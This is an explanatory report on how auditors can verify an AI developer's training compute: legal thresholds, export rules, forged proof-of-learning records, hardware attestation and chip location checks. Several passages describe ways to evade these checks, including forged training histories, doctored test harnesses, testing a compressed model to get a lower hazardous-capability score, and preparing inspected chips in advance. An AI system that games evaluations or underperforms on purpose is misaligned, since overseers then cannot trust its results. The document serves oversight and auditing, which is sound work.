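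The main US threshold is 10^26 operations. The developer exceeds it if all its computing counts, but is well under it if only the main run counts. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which brings the developer's total to 8.5 × 10^25. The bill's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs, and the developer exceeds the threshold only if both count. A recital in the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data in the cumulative total, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning, but doesn't mention abandoned runs.

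Including a parent model can change the total more. Suppose the developer had started from an older model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, then done the same main run. The new work alone is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition includes the original run and doesn't require the same company to have carried it out. A company that modifies someone else's model may therefore have to count computation that it has no records of.

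An auditor should ask for a separate figure for each row, including those the developer believes it may leave out. The developer can then argue openly about the legal definition.

### What developers report in the EU

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The invented model's main run alone is well over this threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, and a company may contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

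The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification includes the estimated computation and how it was calculated. Of the reporting duties described here, only this one clearly gives a regulator a figure for computing power.

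The Commission's guidelines let developers choose their estimation method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. For any estimate this close to the 10^25 threshold, an auditor should recalculate the total from the underlying records.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all (Sayssa 2025, *Training compute*). A developer can't get below it by shrinking a model, because the larger model's computation still counts. This applies both to distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, and to quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely.

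A company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For the invented model, that threshold is 2 × 10^25. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, a modifier that says it doesn't know the figure therefore faces a stricter test, which removes one reason to avoid asking for it.

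### What three US states require

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have begun training one and intend to exceed that figure. They must publish a report with each such model, giving details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Neither this report nor the risk summaries required of large developers (those with revenue above $500 million) have to state how much computation was used in training.

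A developer that counts 8.5 × 10^25 operations and concludes that the law doesn't apply has no duty to tell anyone how it reached that figure. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but a false figure for computing power might not fall into either category.

New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill to amend the RAISE Act, uses the same threshold and nearly the same counting rule. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, listing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill doesn't mention computing power in this requirement, although the office may ask for more information.

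Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The hypothetical run used 43.2 million chip-hours, which would cost about $86 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The maximum first penalty for wrongly staying silent would be just over 1% of that.

Illinois has gone further on auditing. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The act mirrors the California and New York laws. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as applying to models trained with "massive computing power" by companies with more than $500 million in revenue. An analysis for the California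 State Assembly records that lawmakers there dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. An auditor in Illinois should take the exact threshold from the enacted statute and check which of the developer's models exceed it, because the audit would otherwise miss any model the developer left off its list.

These thresholds may change. The California Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Audit contracts should name the version of the definition they use.

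### The federal order of 2023

The US federal government also required reporting for a little over a year, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, equal to 100,000 of the invented chips, so the owner of the 20,000-chip cluster would not have had to report it.

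The order also called for reports from cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. These reports would have given the government a record that the developer didn't write. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order's thresholds may still appear in older compliance manuals, but they no longer apply.

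### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A new federal rule applies to data centres for a different reason. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover providing cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it wants to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

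The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also covers a later change of use, so an operator that bought its chips for other customers may still need a licence.

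"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. If the invented chip reaches its peak with 16-bit numbers, it scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the threshold is 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore affects customers far smaller than those the state laws cover.

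In practice, a data-centre operator has to do several things:

- find out where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- add up the capacity that serves the affected customers, including capacity in linked data centres that share work;
- watch for customers or uses that change after the chips arrive;
- get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, which means by 17 February 2027, if it already provides significant computing power to these companies.

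Under the rule, operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

As a by-product of the rule, data-centre operators would write records about customers and capacity. These would help an auditor show how many chips a developer could use, but only for customers the rule concerns. The threshold depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it can reach, so an operator can apply it without learning whether the customer trained a model. The rule gives an auditor no new information about a US laboratory that runs its own data centre.

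### What outsiders can see

An auditor can also estimate a run's computing power from evidence that other people produce. The table applies each kind of evidence to the invented run, assuming each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment together draw 1.4 kilowatts.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | 43.2 million chip-hours | Chips the developer owns, and what the rented chips computed |
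| Chip sales | Purchases of at least 20,000 chips | Rented or resold chips, and whether the chips were running |
| Electricity use | About 60 gigawatt-hours over 90 days | The difference between training and answering users |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling for about 28 megawatts | The chips inside and the work they do |

Bills are the most precise of these. An auditor should get them directly from the cloud company, because a developer with accounts at three providers could hand over the bills from only two. The November rule will make chip sales somewhat easier to follow in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It requires licences for exports of advanced chips to those countries, and exporters who use the exemption for qualifying US-headquartered companies must report those transactions.

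All four kinds of evidence measure capacity or activity, not training. The hidden rows in the counting example total 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the full cluster about 65 days. An electricity meter would record the power used on those days, but the developer could say the chips were serving customers, which also takes a lot of power.

The evidence is more useful for setting an upper limit on the computing power used. Suppose an auditor establishes that a developer had no more than 43.2 million chip-hours in total. Even at 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed only 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the developer stayed below 10^26 operations. This conclusion does not hold if the developer had other chips, or if the true utilisation was above 64%.

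Epoch AI uses public evidence to estimate how much computing power went into training hundreds of models. Where a developer publishes the parameters and tokens, Epoch can use the formula. Otherwise it works from hardware, training time or comparisons with similar models. It also studies satellite images and permits to estimate the power of large data centres. Epoch describes its "confident" estimates of models as accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30.

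These margins are wide for legal purposes. A "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25 means anything from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, a range that includes both the EU and American thresholds. Such an estimate would give a regulator good reason to request records from a developer that hasn't reported its computing power, but it couldn't show that the developer had broken the law.

### Rerunning parts of the training

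The strongest evidence about a declared training run would come from repeating part of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a developer save snapshots of its model during training and record the data and settings used between snapshots. A checker can then restart from one snapshot, repeat the training up to the next and compare the result with the saved snapshot.

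In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a system for enforcing limits on training based on this idea. Developers would keep enough information about each run for inspectors to confirm how it produced the model. Chips would save occasional snapshots of what they were running, so that a developer couldn't just leave a run off the list of runs it reports. Governments would track who owned the chips.

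Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used the term "proof-of-training-data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* for any procedure by which a developer can convince a checker which data produced a model. Knowing the data and the model's size also gives the computation. For the invented run, a check along these lines would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random seed that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. This makes it harder to start secretly from a parent model.
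2. During training, the developer saves 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots and immediately sends the auditor a hash of each one and of the data used since the last.
3. After training, the auditor picks segments at random. The developer supplies the snapshots and data, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
4. The auditor repeats each chosen segment and compares the final parameters with the next snapshot.

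Each segment covers 20 billion tokens and takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty segments make up 3% of the run and take 1.3 million chip-hours, which would cost about $2.6 million at $2 per chip-hour and take 27 days on 2,000 chips. The auditor would have a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment if a tenth of the segments were false, and a 26% chance if only 1% were.

Storing the snapshots also takes a lot of space. A snapshot that can restart training needs about 12 bytes per parameter, or 6 terabytes for this model, so 1,000 snapshots would fill 6,000 terabytes. More frequent snapshots would reduce the computation needed to repeat each segment but take up more space. To protect its trade secrets, the developer will probably also insist that the auditor work on the developer's machines.

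Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud also found a test that takes less computing power, because the auditor has to run the model but not retrain it. A model tends to do unusually well for a while on text it has just seen. The auditor can therefore test a snapshot on some of the data that the developer says it has just used, and on similar data that it hasn't. If the snapshot does no better on the first set, the developer probably didn't train on that data at that point.

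### Forged training records

Researchers soon showed that a developer could fake the original kind of proof. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Rui Zhang and colleagues (2022) produced records that passed the check with much less computation than real training. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the method's inventors, described forgeries that took even less computation and worked under different settings of the check.

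Both kinds of forgery exploit the tolerance in the comparison. Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same parameters, because of the rounding differences that also affect reruns of a model's answers. The checker therefore has to accept a near match, and a forger can look for false snapshots that are near enough. Fang and colleagues concluded that building a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how training changes a model.

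Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud report that their methods caught every attack known from this research at the time. This is encouraging, but new attacks might still evade the methods, and the experiments used models far smaller than today's largest.

These forgeries matter most when someone wants credit for training that never happened, for instance to claim ownership of a stolen model. A developer trying to stay below a legal threshold wants instead to make a large run look small. It could do that by forging a shorter training history, so an auditor can't ignore these attacks.

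### Exact reruns

A more recent paper, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), proposes a way to remove the tolerance. The developer trains with extra precision, rounds the results and saves a record of the rounding decisions, so that a checker with a different type of chip can reproduce the training exactly. The paper demonstrates this with two models, the larger with 117 million parameters. The invented model is more than 4,000 times as large.

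*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, in which several companies perform the same job. Its software fixes the order of the calculations so that different chips give identical results. If the companies' answers differ, a referee traces the disagreement to a single operation and repeats only that. The referee does very little computation, and the method gives the right answer as long as at least one company is honest. But someone has to pay for a second complete run, which would be another $86 million for the invented model, so an auditor would have to use the method on segments instead.

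Cankaya's bit-exact reruns from 2026 covered a model's answers, not its training. Training is harder to reproduce because each step starts from the result of the one before, so a small difference early in a segment can grow. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues studied how countries could check each other's compliance. They recommend combining several independent methods, including whistleblower programmes, but warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

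Even an exact rerun would verify only part of the total in the counting example. It could confirm the 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP of the main run and, with good records, the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The training data would include the synthetic text but not show the computation used to generate it, and the abandoned runs would not appear at all. To find this missing computation, the auditor needs a full list of the developer's chips and an explanation of what each was used for when it wasn't running the main run.

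## Taking the record from hardware instead of the company's software

To check the invented training run, the auditor needed to know what each of the developer's 20,000 chips had been doing. The developer's job scheduler records this, but the developer controls the scheduler. Instead, a device could write the record and sign it with a key that the developer can't reach. Weapons inspectors have worked on this approach since the early 1970s, because they have to place their instruments on the territory of the country they are inspecting.

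### A seismic sensor in someone else's ground

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the US were designing seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Simmons describes their problem in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*. The US, as the monitor, had to be sure that the data came from its own sensor and that nobody had altered them. The Soviet Union, as the host, had to be able to read everything the station sent, or the US could have used it to send home information the treaty didn't cover. Encrypting the data would have satisfied the US, but the Soviet Union couldn't have read them.

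An AI audit has the same two parties, with the developer as the host and the auditor as the monitor. The developer wants to verify that no trade secrets or user data leave the building.

In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station sent its readings unencrypted, followed by a short tag calculated from all of them with a secret key. The US used the same key to check the tag. The host could read the data at once, but could confirm that the tag contained no hidden message only after the US handed over the key. Both sides relied on the difficulty of finding a key. The host would have had to work out the secret key from the readings and tags to forge data, and the US could have hidden a message only by finding a key that turned the readings into exactly the tag it wanted. Changing the key for each short block of data could cut the wait to little more than the time a signal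 takes to make a return trip by satellite.

Public-key cryptography removed the wait. In the toy signature described earlier, the signer publishes 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. Suppose the US seals the 7 inside the sensor, which erases it if anyone opens the package. For a reading of 4, the sensor sends 16. The host multiplies three 16s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original reading. The host can therefore read every message, and can hold each one back until it has read it.

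A host could still make up a number. If it sent 9, the US would decode it as 3, which might be a plausible reading. Simmons's sensor therefore adds its station number, the date, the time and a message number to each reading. With keys of realistic size, a made-up message would almost never decode to a reading with those details correct.

The US still knew the secret key, so it could forge evidence of a Soviet test, and the Soviet Union could dismiss genuine evidence as a forgery. This didn't matter if the US only wanted to decide for itself whether to leave the treaty, but it did if the US had to convince the United Nations. The solution was for each party to build a signing device with its own secret key, and to connect the devices in a row. Everyone gets all the decoding keys. Nobody can then forge a message without the help of every other party, and if the host publishes its own secret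 key to cast doubt on the data, the other signatures still show that the data is genuine.

Simmons's later paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, describes a system in which each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. An AI audit could use the same arrangement, with one device from the developer, one from the auditor and one from a regulator. But the paper deals only with manipulation of the data and assumes that the sensor works and is in the right place.

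### Seals, cameras and locked vaults

Operators of real monitoring networks can't assume that nobody has tampered with a sensor. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network that detects nuclear tests protects its stations. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's state. Analysts also look for sudden changes in the background noise and compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. A signature on the data would not reveal that someone had muffled a sensor, but this comparison might, if the station missed an earthquake that every other station recorded.

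The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its instruments may have to run for three months between an inspector's visits, so *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) lists as a basic requirement that inspectors can recognise falsified data. Much of the work relies on seals, which show whether someone has opened a container but don't prevent it. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

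IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) gives a picture of the equipment in use by June 2025:

- a new passive seal that inspectors can check on the spot, which reduces the need to send seals back to headquarters;
- a new electronic seal, in use at eight facilities in four countries;
- laser curtains that detect anyone entering a storage area, at five facilities in four countries;
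- cameras and unattended monitors, some of which send their data to headquarters.

These digital systems were available more than 99.9% of the time, which matters because gaps in the record are a problem for both nuclear inspectors and AI auditors. National authorities also supplied some of the cameras, for equipment they use jointly with the agency. AI developers would probably ask for similar arrangements, and Simmons's work suggests that an auditor could accept them if each side added its own signing device.

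### How a chip vouches for its software

Many modern processors contain a secure enclave, which is similar to Simmons's sealed sensor. The enclave shields a program and its data from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software the enclave is running. Chip makers sell this combination as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who want to process sensitive data on rented machines.

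An attestation works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a new random number, so that the developer can't reuse an old attestation.
2. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software and settings loaded into it. This hash is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that software can't read out of the chip.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with that of an approved version, and confirms that the random number is the right one.

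Changing one line of the software changes the measurement. If the doctored harness in Dai and colleagues' experiment had been loaded into an enclave, an auditor who knew the original harness's measurement would have rejected it before the first run.

But SWE-agent would have passed this check and still produced transcripts with gaps. The code that drops some of a model's messages is part of its ordinary program, so its measurement would match the approved version. Someone has to read the code before approving it and then build the program from that code to find out what its measurement should be.

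### One test run through the chain

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to testing AI models. Suppose an auditor has 500 questions that it doesn't want a model's developer to see, and the developer doesn't want the auditor to copy the model.

An enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a new key pair. Its attestation covers both the software and the public key, so the developer and the auditor know that the matching secret key exists only inside that enclave. The developer encrypts the model with the public key and uploads it, and the auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.

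The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the scoring code in a walled-off area where it can't interfere with the rest of the system. Only a total score comes out. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and publishes it in a tamper-evident public log. (The fixed-size records that Kao designed for such logs can include a hash of an attestation.)

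When the model goes on sale, a second enclave loads it and stops if the model's hash differs from that of the tested model. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its score. This would have settled part of the dispute over o3, because customers could have seen that the public model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested.

The design also makes it harder for the developer to repeat a test until it gives a good score. Every new enclave has a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again for each run and can count the runs. The design doesn't try to stop the developer from cutting the connection before the enclave publishes a bad result, but the auditor would know that a run had ended without a score.

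Publishing only a total protects both sides' secrets, but the auditor gets no transcripts, so a model that fooled the scoring code would receive full credit.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without AI chips. They tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table shows the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the overall speed and cost.

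| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but that figure compares runs without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the attested run in an enclave cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip. The hacking test that Dubois and colleagues describe can use a billion tokens. At that length, it would take about 17 years and cost $58,000 on one enclave, compared with 57 days and $1,200 on one AI chip.

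Most of this difference comes from the lack of an AI chip, not from the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses AI chips with confidential computing to cost about 5 times as much as an unprotected run. They wrote in 2025 that such a version worked only for models that fit on a single chip, which ruled out the largest ones. Chip makers may have lifted this limit since, so an auditor should check what the developer's hardware supports.

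Limited memory also forced the team to compress the model. The design includes an attestation that a compressed model came from a particular full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model on the AI chip, which the researchers attributed to the compression and a lower limit on how much text the model could handle. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge might prefer that the auditor test a compressed version.

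### A grant application through the same chain

The prototype's attestation begins when material enters the enclave, so it can't show what happened to that material beforehand. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) extends the record back to the original file. It presents a design, without a prototype, for a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring guide secret so that applicants can't write proposals to suit them. A rejected applicant wants evidence that the agency used the declared model and guide on the proposal as submitted.

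The agency's software hashes the submitted file, removes hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave checks this second hash, adds the instructions and scoring guide, and hashes the complete prompt. After the model answers, the enclave signs a bundle containing all these hashes, the answer, the measurement and a timestamp from an outside authority.

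An appeals board can then check five things:

- the attestation leads back to the chip's manufacturer;
- the measurement matches the approved model, scoring guide and instructions;
- the answer is the one the model gave;
- the submitted file is the one the applicant sent;
- the timestamp is earlier than the complaint.

If an official later changed a score from 62 to 55, the signature would no longer match. But the cleaning software runs outside the enclave, where the agency's staff could alter it. The board should therefore clean the original file again and compare the hashes.

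The board also needs a trustworthy list of approved versions. In the design, the agency signs the list when it adopts its policy and publishes the list in a tamper-evident log, so that it can't secretly rewrite the rules afterwards. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because an agency that approves its own software has a conflict of interest. An AI developer that approves its own software has the same conflict. If the developer can add a new harness to the list on the morning of a test, the attestation shows only that the developer used software it had approved itself.

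### What the other machines were doing

Bicakci claims only that attestation shows that the approved model, in the approved environment, processed the recorded input and gave the recorded answer. It doesn't show that the model is accurate or unbiased, or that the scoring guide is sensible, so a bad test can still produce a bad result with a valid signature.

The measurement covers only what the enclave loaded when it started, so it stays the same if the approved software later fetches and runs other code. If an agent in an enclave uses an outside tool, the enclave can record the tool's reply but can't verify that it is true.

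The most important gap for an AI audit is that an attestation covers only the machine that produced it. A developer could run an approved model in attested enclaves for the auditor while running something else on other machines. For example, an auditor could not tell from the official servers' attestations whether an engineer was running an untested model on a research machine.

Requiring an attestation from every chip would help if the auditor had a full list of the chips. Suppose the developer declares 20,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared training run. An auditor who picks 60 chips at random, without warning, and demands an attestation from each has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. If an engineer instead runs an unreleased model on one server with eight chips, the chance of picking at least one of those eight is about 2.4%, or zero if the server isn't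 on the list. Attestation is therefore more useful for checking a claim about a large training run than for checking that nobody used a model too early.

Nuclear inspectors also have trouble finding undeclared sites, and seals on the declared ones don't help with that. The IAEA therefore also uses satellite images, trade information and environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear material. AI computation leaves no such traces, but it uses a lot of electricity. To find machines the developer left off the list, an auditor would have to rely more on sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. To check what the listed machines did, the auditor would have to rely more on repeating segments of the training.

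### When the audited company owns the chip

Buyers of confidential computing mostly want protection from people who reach a machine through software, such as a cloud company's administrators. In an AI audit, the party under suspicion may own the server and have unsupervised physical access to it for years. TEE.fail showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations. Intel and AMD, two of the main makers of server processors, responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

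That is a reasonable position for a company selling to cloud customers, but it leaves the auditor without protection against the party most likely to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before TEE.fail, relied on encrypted memory to keep physical attackers out. Bicakci thinks the danger of forged attestations comes mainly from states that know the chip's design in detail. But a leading AI developer has some of the world's best hardware engineers, so an auditor shouldn't assume that only a government could forge them.

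Arms control suggests several answers. The auditor can put the server in a sealed cabinet with an intrusion switch and a camera, or the two sides can agree to run the test in a third party's data centre. The server can also erase its keys when someone opens it, as Simmons's sensor would. Each brings back guards, visits and paperwork that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another answer is to use chips from more than one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the parties could run the same test on several kinds of enclave and decide later which attestations to trust. A forger would have to break all of them to fake a consistent result. However, each added kind of enclave gives a thief another way to steal the model or the test questions, because breaking any one of them would be enough.

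The auditor still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, because a leak of its signing keys could allow false attestations. In the prototype, the manufacturer was Amazon, which also hosted the machine. Amazon develops its own AI models, so an auditor checking those models would need hardware from another manufacturer.

### Four places to put the recorder

Confidential computing is one of four main ways to take a record from hardware. The other three would tell an auditor different things.

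A 2025 proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would place a second processor beside each AI chip, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor would monitor how the developer used the chip, and could log that use or block work that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on training computation. Shavit's 2023 plan for chips that save occasional snapshots is an earlier, simpler version. Of the four proposals, only the 2025 one would let a chip enforce a rule as well as record a breach. Its supporters want the whole design to be public so that rival companies and countries can inspect it, but someone would still have to check that the factory followed the design.

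Location checks estimate where a chip is, which can help an auditor compile the list of chips that random checks depend on. They can't show what a chip is computing.

Network recorders attached to a data centre's cables would copy or hash the traffic between machines. They resemble Dai and colleagues' outside log, but would cover a whole building. The auditor could later ask the developer to explain a random sample of the traffic, for example by rerunning the computation that produced it.

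If each of the invented cluster's 20,000 chips sends 400 gigabits a second, the recorders would have to handle up to 1,000 terabytes a second, so they could keep hashes and a few samples but not the traffic itself. Recording only what enters and leaves the cluster is much easier. Ten million requests at 10 kilobytes each come to 100 gigabytes a month, which fits on a cheap memory card. But a recorder at the cluster's edge would miss a job whose data never left the cluster, and a recorder between servers would miss work that one server did alone.

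| Method | Readiness | Added cost | Use in existing data centres | Trust in the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale; researchers have built a prototype for attested tests | About 5 times for a test on AI chips, by Schnabl and colleagues' estimate | Only on chips that have the feature | High: the auditor relies on the maker's keys and firmware |
| Chips that log or limit work | A design proposal | Unknown; needs a second processor and an enclosure | Difficult, because it changes the hardware around each chip | Lower if the design is public, but the auditor must still trust the factory |
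| Location checks | In use on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips | The software is free | Operators can install the software | High: NVIDIA makes both the chip and the software |
| Network recorders | A proposal, though ordinary devices for copying network traffic exist | Unknown; depends on how much traffic they keep | Possible without changing the chips | Little in the chip maker, but the auditor must trust the recorder |

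The lack of overhead figures is a serious gap. Bicakci advises agencies to measure an enclave's overhead on their own systems, because it depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how the data move. This advice also applies to a developer deciding whether to accept any of the other methods.

For an audit in the near future, network recorders seem to fit Simmons's solution best. The developer and the auditor can each build one and attach it to the same cable, and neither has to trust the other's device or wait for a new generation of chips. Confidential computing is more mature and suits a single test run, where the two sides can agree on one machine and seal it.

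### NVIDIA's location software

Location checks have advanced fastest, because the US wants to stop smugglers from moving AI chips to China. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026, it announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, will have to use the tool. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official NVIDIA partners.

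The tool estimates a chip's location from data the server reports and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a chip a question and gets the answer within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip near Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer.

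A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a fast answer is good evidence that a chip is nearby, as long as the answer carries a signature that only that chip could make. A slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy or the signal may have taken a long route. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. An auditor can't use it to tell which building on a campus a chip is in.

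NVIDIA's data would still be an unusual record, because the company that operates the chips doesn't write all of it. NVIDIA isn't neutral, though, since it earns money from every chip it sells, including those that smugglers later buy. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the US, so it wouldn't give an auditor a list of the chips in an American lab's own data centre.

### The chip makers' objections and the Chip Security Act

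The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of check compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have one year after the act became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. It could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count.

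The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, disputes this. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an interview in which Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

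NVIDIA's requirement for neoclouds, announced less than three weeks after that interview, weakens the feasibility objection to rough location checks. The objection is still strong against chips that log or limit their workloads, which nobody has yet shown to work at scale. But the text that Rehman quotes requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the act becomes law, so it wouldn't force a manufacturer to install something that didn't work.

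The chipmakers' other main objection is security. In August 2025, David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued against building kill switches and back doors into chips because hackers and hostile governments could find and use them. This is a good argument against a chip that an outsider can turn off, but a weaker one against a chip that can only sign a statement about its software or report its location. Someone who stole that chip's signing key could forge its reports but not turn it off. Supporters of built-in limits reply that a public design would let outsiders find weaknesses before an attacker did. Reber's concern would still apply to any control that accepted new instructions after the chip was sold.

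Rehman, who has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak because inspections at regular intervals would give smugglers time to move chips back before the inspectors arrived. The visits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The calculation with 60 random chips also depends on inspections being unpredictable, because a developer that knew the date and the chips in advance could load approved software on those 60 the night before.

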